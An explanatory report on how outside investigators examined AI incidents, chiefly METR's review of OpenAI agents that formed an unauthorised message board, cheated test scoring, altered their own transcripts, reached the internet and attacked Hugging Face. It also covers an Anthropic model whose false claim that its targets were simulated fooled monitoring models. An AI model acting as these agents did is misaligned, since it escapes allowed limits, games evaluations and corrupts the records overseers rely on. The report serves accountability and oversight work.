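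An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, so at least 86 had both motives. It judged that the scoring was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. This matters for the remedy, because locking away the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack. But the judgement about main motives is less certain than the counts, and the investigators did not have time to check the model's labels in detail.

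### How a fuller dataset changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then roughly 200 more after they asked for broader data. Its staff had found these by searching for signs of the break-in. This method made sense for studying the break-in, but it was a poor way to find out what else the agents were doing.

The investigators checked how many of the agents' transcripts were missing. They had a nearly complete copy of the agents' main message board, so they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

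METR had already told OpenAI that it was willing to publish with incomplete data, as long as it described the gap. OpenAI initially chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After the check, OpenAI put together a fuller set of data and invited the investigators back.

OpenAI selected the new set of about 1,200 transcripts with one simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the investigators matched 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

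The fuller data changed the investigators' account of the incident as well as adding detail. After the second visit, they still couldn't tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was, and they had mistaken an agent's name, which kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of a joint project. On the third visit, they could trace how the attack had grown out of large joint projects to cheat the scoring. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit.

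OpenAI's first selection could have been misleading even if OpenAI did not intend to mislead anyone. Suppose the company in the ibuprofen case handed over every chat that mentioned warfarin, but no others. An outsider would not see the chatbot's bad advice about other drugs, and might conclude that the fault was limited to warfarin.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that about 7% of the agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts. The alterations they found were obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones that would make the transcripts unreliable as evidence.

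### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun the model with altered evidence, the way Anthropic later did with Claude Mythos 5. They had to infer motives mostly from the agents' written reasoning, which is an unreliable guide.

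There was also far too much for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the reviewing model suggested that the first summary may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

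Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested new monitoring models on its own incidents. The models would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted Claude's claim that its targets were simulated. An AI analyst can evidently be too trusting of another AI's explanation, which is a serious weakness when investigators are trying to check that explanation.

METR thinks that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that nobody could have reviewed so much material in six days without AI.

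OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the arrangement. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, cut some background on how it had trained and used the research model, and commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from these cuts and any others noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

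The limits on scope matter more for attribution. The seven questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company responded. The investigation also covered only June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and broke further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. A statement about redactions can assure readers that OpenAI cut nothing important from METR's answers, but not that OpenAI had agreed to the most important questions.

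### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. It covers some of what METR's scope left out, including training and earlier warnings, but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Here is how the findings fit the three explanations:

| Explanation | What the two reports found | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical error | Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in supporting software. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Many of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. | How much each fault contributed |
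| Evaluation gap | Staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the tests continued. | Who heard about the warnings, and why they did not lead to more action |
| Commercial pressure | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, two days after finding a serious compromise. | Who approved this, and why |

There is strong evidence that agents used the message board partly because some of their tasks were impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, so impossible tasks were probably only part of the reason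 they joined.

These tasks were a flaw in a test, but they helped to provoke the behaviour, so they are not an evaluation gap in the usual sense.

The ignored warnings fit that description better. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, where they found agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the tests. After an outage on July 4, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

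OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board or its significance in early July. Other staff had noted the board on June 27, but the information apparently did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI also conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair defence for the May sighting, which may have looked like a curiosity, but a weaker one for July 5, when responders already knew that agents had taken over a system.

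### The decision to resume testing

The July 7 restart passes the but-for test, because those agents would almost certainly not have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had kept its cybersecurity tests paused for another week.

OpenAI gives the date of the restart but no reason for it. METR's timeline records that OpenAI approved the restart but also gives no reason, and none of the seven questions was about that decision. So neither investigation tested whether commercial pressure contributed to the attack.

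One plausible innocent explanation is that engineers had found a flaw, fixed it, and thought the tests were safe to run again. The main research model was not intended for release, so it had no launch date. However, METR did not investigate whether OpenAI would have used it to help train other models that did have launch dates. If House Democrats described the exchange in their letter accurately, it would also make schedule pressure more likely.

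An investigator would need the record of the July 7 approval to choose between these explanations. The record might show who gave the approval, whether they knew about the message board, whether anyone had asked for a longer pause, and which launches were waiting for the results. California's lawsuit may eventually produce it.

OpenAI may already know the answer. It wrote that its report focused on technical lessons, and that it was separately reviewing how it responds to this kind of incident. It also said that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers. This may let OpenAI claim legal privilege over some of their work.

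### Objections and the investigators' defence

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, but they object that there were only three of them and that they had only six days. They accept that OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for the limits, but they object that a company with a large stake in the outcome "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw".

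The choice of questions supports their case. OpenAI added a good question about whether the test contributed, which led to the finding about impossible tasks. But that finding attributes the incident partly to a test that outsiders had designed, and there was no similar question about OpenAI's decision to keep running it.

METR is unusually frank about the pressures it faced. It depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in after future incidents. It admits these concerns affected some of its judgments during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its claims and conclusions. It also says OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data.

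The three visits support that last point. The investigators complained that their data was incomplete and got more, even though the new data made the incident look more complicated and the agents more capable. This is good evidence that OpenAI was not trying to control the answers to the seven questions. It is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI would have responded to a request for the July 7 approval, since it had not agreed to that question.

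Neither side thinks voluntary access is enough. Jackson and Ford report that Cotra, one of the investigators, said nobody should have to rely on companies choosing to bring in outsiders or share data. Employees may also be more guarded next time, since OpenAI later fired the investigation's technical contact for disputed reasons.

### The law firm that investigated Cruise

A company may give an outside investigator much wider access when the company is the one hiring. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash, and an engineering firm, Exponent, examined the technical cause.

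Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including emails and chat messages, and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. This let it establish facts that the car's data could not show. For example, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash, but Cruise's representatives did not bring it up. They planned to rely on a video of the crash to show the dragging, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of the video clearly.

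In its report, published in January 2024, the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. It concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators.

Ten months later, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence an investigation. Its written report on the crash to the national road safety regulator had left out the dragging. Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid a conviction if it keeps to certain terms.

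These conclusions don't directly contradict each other. A lack of proof of intent doesn't prove good faith, and a company may make an admission partly to avoid a trial. Still, on a question that mattered greatly to Cruise, the firm it hired reached a milder conclusion than the one Cruise later accepted from prosecutors. The federal case concerned only what Cruise said after the crash, so it did not show whether commercial pressure had put the robotaxi on the road too early.

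### Access against independence

METR was more independent of OpenAI than Quinn Emanuel was of Cruise, but it saw less of the evidence that could reveal a motive. This trade-off is hard to avoid when access is voluntary, because a company has good reason to be more careful about showing its emails to independent researchers than to lawyers it has hired.

The ibuprofen case shows what each kind of investigation is worth. Suppose an analyst starts with a 25% probability that commercial pressure mattered, and an investigation then reports no sign of it. Suppose also that investigators never report pressure that wasn't there. The figures in the middle column are invented:

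| What the investigators can do | Chance that they report pressure if it mattered | Probability of pressure after they report none |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the chatbot's transcripts | 0% | 25% |
| Read the company's emails and publish freely | 80% | 6% |
| Read the emails, but soften half of what they find for their client | 40% | 17% |

On these numbers, the analyst learns more about motive from the hired lawyers than from completely independent researchers who never see the company's emails. But the analyst has to guess how often the lawyers soften their findings. If they always do, the analyst learns no more from their report than from the transcripts. The NTSB can avoid most of this problem because it doesn't need a company's invitation to investigate.

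### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The review uncovered the first three of Anthropic's four 2026 incidents.

In September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents, on broader terms than at OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

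Access to employees could matter more than the extra time, because METR could ask them about the missing safety checks that Anthropic did not explain in its summary. METR may also need help from outside Anthropic, because the same partner company built all the tests. METR may be the first to examine the fourth incident in depth, since Anthropic had studied it only briefly when it announced the agreement.

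In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. At OpenAI, the investigators had to request each dataset and could not search the company's systems themselves. Employee-level access might remove that restriction, but access for safety reviews might not cover emails about schedules, or the 2026 incidents at all.

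An eight-week investigation that began in September would have ended in November. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it asked about deadlines or what Anthropic's employees told it.

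## What independent investigators would need to access

METR's investigators could see what OpenAI's agents had done, but not why OpenAI restarted its tests. The lawyers who investigated Cruise could read its emails, but they were working for Cruise. To test all three explanations after an AI incident, investigators would need both records of what the AI did and the company's internal communications, and someone other than the company would have to decide what they could see.

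### Which records answer which question

Suppose investigators with full legal powers arrive at the company in the ibuprofen case. Each explanation depends on different records, which different people hold and which disappear at different speeds:

| Explanation | What investigators need | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What could substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical error | Transcripts | The developer, or the business that runs the product | At Anthropic in 2025, 30 days by default and up to two years for detected policy violations | The user's saved copy; logs from any outside system the AI touched |
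| Technical error | The exact model version, system prompt and settings | The developer's engineers | The model lasts until someone deletes it, but settings can change within hours | The same version on another company's cloud service |
| Technical error | Training data and checkpoints | The training team and data suppliers | Varies, and checkpoints take up a lot of storage | The company runs the investigators' searches and returns the results |
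| Evaluation gap | Test plans, including dropped tests | The evaluation team and outside testers | Until someone edits the plan, unless the software keeps old versions | Outside testers' bookings and invoices |
| Evaluation gap | Raw results and testers' warnings | The testers and their chat channels | Results may last for years, but chat messages may delete themselves in days | New runs of the same tests; testers' own notes |
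| Commercial pressure | Decision records and launch schedules | Product managers and executives | As long as the company keeps emails and calendars | Messages that told customers or suppliers the launch date |
| Commercial pressure | Budgets, bonus terms and board papers | Finance and personnel departments; the company secretary | Usually years. British companies must keep board minutes for ten. | Investor filings and published executive pay |
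| Commercial pressure | Private interviews | Current and former employees | Memories fade and people leave | Sworn written statements |

Most of the substitutes are much weaker than the originals. An invoice showing that the company cancelled two pharmacists in May would reveal that someone had cut the medical test, but not why.

Transcripts are usually the most urgent thing to save, but sometimes the developer has none. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the developer stores nothing by default unless the law requires it. If a pharmacy chain had offered the chatbot under such an agreement, the only transcript might be the one on the man's phone.

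Evidence of commercial pressure lasts longer on average, but the most useful part may not. The manager's chat message about the medical test could be deleted within days, even though the bonus terms will still be on file next year.

Bonus terms deserve more attention than they get. Boeing's managers could say they barely knew about the Southwest contract, but a manager nearly always knows what her own bonus depends on. If the manager who cut the test had a bonus that depended on launching by the end of May, investigators would have evidence of a personal incentive, but they would still need to show that it changed her decision.

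### What researchers have asked for

Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information that could help explain an incident involving an AI agent. They want developers to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component of the agent, with timestamps and version identifiers. Developers would also keep a change log for each new version of the model, covering its training data, feedback and learning methods. They would record details about tools, such as the contents of an online shopping cart before and after the agent used it. Developers could keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions.

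With those records, an investigator could probably find the update that taught the chatbot to reassure people. The system documentation would include evaluation methods and results, so it might also show that no test covered drug combinations. But the 18 items don't include launch schedules, budgets or the reasons for approving a release.

METR published its own proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, in July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it would let outside researchers run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, they would remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour went away.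 They would also check whether the developer's planned fix dealt with the cause.

METR wants these investigations to uncover the "motives" of the AI agents behind an incident. An investigator with access to staff could also ask an engineer about deadlines, but none of the questions that The Decoder reports would require asking that.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outsiders examine how a developer trained a model as well as the finished product. They could start by testing checkpoints and then inspect training data. They could also carry out process reviews, for which the developer records each problem it noticed during training and what it did in response. Apollo worries that a developer who keeps fixing visible symptoms may end up with a model that only looks well behaved.

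A company could keep the same kind of log for launches. A decision record might read "12 May: medical test removed, because the launch moved to 16 May", with a name beside it, and would take about a minute to write. The closest existing proposal is probably from Sidhu and colleagues, who want companies to preserve records of how they approved decisions and escalated concerns.

The technical proposals understandably leave this out, because they are mostly meant to predict how a model will behave next. A bonus plan is little help with that, but it is much more helpful for predicting whether the company will cut another test.

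### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place the model runs and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has a stake in the idea, but the argument about timing is hard to dispute.

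Embedding evaluators also helps with attribution. An evaluator in the office when the manager cut the medical test could have recorded the manager's reason that day, before anyone knew that a man would be hurt.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced METR's employee-level access on October 15, lists criteria for evaluators, including that they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. The terms seem to be improving quickly. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had written under an older agreement. The review disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

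Embedded evaluators would be a poor choice to lead an investigation after an incident, though, and should probably be witnesses instead. If they had known about the missing test and kept quiet, they would have their own reasons to play it down.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR has also carried out a much longer study at Anthropic than it did at OpenAI. The study estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and did not concern an incident. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

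METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The twofold estimate is also uncertain, since Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

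Readers can't do much to narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

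Six weeks earlier, METR researcher Cotra (2026) had set a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outsiders should have to trust investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the Hugging Face report about as well as she could, which nobody could claim about the Anthropic assessment.

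METR's access uncovered information that the public documents had hidden. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

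The public sentence was defensible, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was. A postmortem could easily overstate a company's certainty in the same way. Investigators should therefore ask for earlier drafts and internal versions, which might contain sentences that lawyers later removed, such as "we may have cut testing too far."

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of the assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that a good reason to keep information from the public is not a reason to keep it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

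Byrne is right that confidential disclosure would address much of Anthropic's stated concern. But a valuable research idea may fit in two sentences, and it could leak through any of his committee's 11 members or their staff. Letting members read the evidence in a secure room with a technical adviser would be safer than sending a copy. It would also be more useful, since most MPs would struggle to assess the evidence alone. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's answer reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That inference is weaker, because anyone who fears an AI race has a safety reason not to help competitors.

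### The powers an investigation needs

Investigators would need stronger rights than METR had at either company, starting with the power to issue a preservation order, a binding instruction to stop deleting records. The order should cover personal phones that employees use for work, since the real reason for a decision may be in a private chat. It should also expire after a few months unless the investigators renew it, so that the company does not have to keep millions of people's conversations indefinitely.

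Investigators must also control the scope of the investigation. At OpenAI, the agreed questions did not cover the decision to restart the tests. Investigators can't know every important question before they see the evidence, so they need the right to add questions later.

Investigators should also choose their own samples and check for gaps as METR did at OpenAI. If a company has left 5% of its messages out of the files it hands over, investigators can pick 60 messages at random from a separate index, such as one on a backup server, and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from those files. They also need records from launches that went well, or they can't tell whether cutting a test was unusual.

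Investigators should interview witnesses without the company's managers or lawyers in the room, though a witness could still bring her own lawyer. The law should also stop the company from asking her afterwards what she said, because a witness who expects that question will be guarded in her answers.

The company could request redactions before publication, but a judge or an independent panel would decide on them. They would allow a redaction only if publishing the passage would cause a specific harm other than embarrassment, such as revealing a training method. If a passage was redacted, the investigators could state what kind of evidence it contained and how much their conclusion depended on it.

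The source of funding matters because investigators may need to publish findings that a company dislikes. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. A levy on all large developers, at a rate set by law, would also pay for computing, and no single company could withdraw its share after an unfavorable report.

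Finally, logs should go straight to a system that neither the AI nor the people responsible for the launch can edit, because some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts. The company could also send an outside body a hash of each day's logs. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, but the code reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. Investigators can recompute the hash months later to check whether anyone has changed the logs since the company sent it. The hash can't show that the logs were accurate or complete at that point.

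### Who should investigate

A government could give these powers to a new accident board or to a regulator, or it could leave the work to evaluators under contract:

| | Accident board set up by law | Regulator | Evaluators under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Could compel every record in the first table | Can compel records, mostly to check compliance | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Main strength | Can look for causes without deciding guilt | Can order a fix or restrict a product | Can start within days and already know the models |
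| Main weakness | Needs a new law and new staff, and can only recommend changes | Witnesses fear penalties, and it may have to judge its own past decisions | The company can end the arrangement |
| Would it test for commercial pressure? | Yes, if the law tells it to | Mainly where a rule makes motive relevant | Only if the company accepts the question |

Regulators can have conflicts of interest too. In the Boeing case, the FAA had certified the plane, and in the Uber case, the NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. A body that had approved the chatbot company's test plan would be a poor judge of whether the plan was adequate.

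CSET has already recommended an independent board for significant AI incidents. In Britain, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has identified some of the same problems without waiting for Anthropic's answer. *Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published in November 2026, lists gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting.

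The best arrangement is probably for a board to lead the investigation and hire groups such as METR and Apollo for the technical work, who would then report to the board instead of the company. A regulator could use the board's factual findings to order changes, while the witnesses' statements stayed confidential. The law should also require the board either to investigate whether commercial pressure contributed to the incident or to state that it didn't investigate this. The NTSB did not settle that question in the Uber case, despite its strong powers.

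Boards take years to create, so investigators will have to rely on contracts for now. A company that wants people to believe its next postmortem could offer most of these terms voluntarily, though it could not stop a court from demanding the same documents.

### Objections to giving outsiders access

Trade secrets are a serious objection to some of these requests. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone can pass on in a few sentences, such as the design of a model. Investigators can examine the first kind on the company's computers, with limits on how much they can copy. For the second, the company has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements, because investigators will remember what they learn. Financial auditors and chip factories already handle secrets like these for competing clients.

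The objection that disclosure would help competitors hardly applies to evidence of commercial pressure. A rival could not build a better chatbot by reading last May's launch calendar or a manager's bonus terms. An old decision record would also be of little use to a competitor once the company has removed any technical details. If the company still refuses to show it, the reason is more likely to be legal risk or embarrassment.

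User privacy is mainly a concern with transcripts. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, and that developers give investigators fuller ones when a case needs them. In the ibuprofen case, the man can agree to share his own conversation. To find how many others got the same advice, the company could run the investigators' search across its logs and return a count, plus a small random sample with the names removed. Investigators also have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators may need to keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them before the test.

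Outside investigators are also a target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It found no sign that they obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The obvious precaution is to keep the most valuable material on the company's premises. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine safeguards for giving outsiders deeper remote access. Under either arrangement, the company may be able to see what investigators search for, so its executives and lawyers should not have access to the search records.

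Companies will often claim legal privilege, sometimes correctly. Privilege protects legal advice, but emailing a launch calendar to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Investigators can require a list of every document the company withholds and ask a judge to rule on the doubtful ones. A harder problem is that in the United States, showing a privileged document to an outsider usually waives the privilege, so a company that cooperates could later have to give its frankest memos to plaintiffs. A law creating an accident board could fix this by providing that disclosure to the board does not waive privilege.

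Companies may also stop disclosing incidents if each disclosure triggers an investigation. Anthropic found its first three incidents of 2026 by searching its own records, and it might have been less willing to search if it had expected months of compulsory interviews. But CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

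A fine for hiding incidents can make disclosure cheaper than concealment. Suppose an investigation costs a company $10 million, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being exposed. If a company that gets caught pays for the investigation plus a fine, the fine must exceed $40 million to make disclosure cheaper on average. If stronger whistleblower protection raises the chance of exposure to 50%, a fine of just over $10 million is enough. This calculation leaves out executives' concern for their reputations.

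The last objection is that too few people could do the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes third-party assessment as still relatively new. METR's study at Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks, about 28 person-weeks. A board with 20 investigators, each working 44 weeks a year, could do roughly 30 studies of that size a year. If an incident investigation took four times as much work, the board could do about eight a year, enough for the worst cases but not for every case of a chatbot giving bad advice.

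The shortage is also mostly of technical investigators. Few people can trace a behaviour back to a training run, but many auditors, employment lawyers and former air accident investigators can read a bonus plan or interview a nervous manager.

### What to ask for in the first week

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, The Decoder reports. A week is long enough to save the evidence and work out the order of events, while experiments on training data can wait. In the ibuprofen case, the investigators should ask for at least these things:

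1. Written confirmation that the company has stopped deleting logs, emails, calendars and chats, including those on personal phones that employees use for work.
2. Sealed copies of the version that gave the bad advice and the version before it, with their system prompts and settings.
3. The man's full transcript, with his permission, and a random sample of other conversations about medicines, which the investigators draw themselves.
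4. The change log for the update, including any changes after release.
5. Every saved version of the test plan, with the raw results and the name of whoever removed a test.
6. The testers' written concerns and the replies they received.
7. The launch approval and every change to the launch date, with the time, the person responsible and the stated reason.
8. The test plans and approvals for the previous three launches.
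9. The bonus terms of everyone who could have delayed the launch, and any board papers that mention it.
10. Private interviews with the testers, the manager who ran the test plan and the executive who approved the release.
11. All drafts of the public postmortem.
12. A list of everything the company has withheld or can't find, with a reason for each item.
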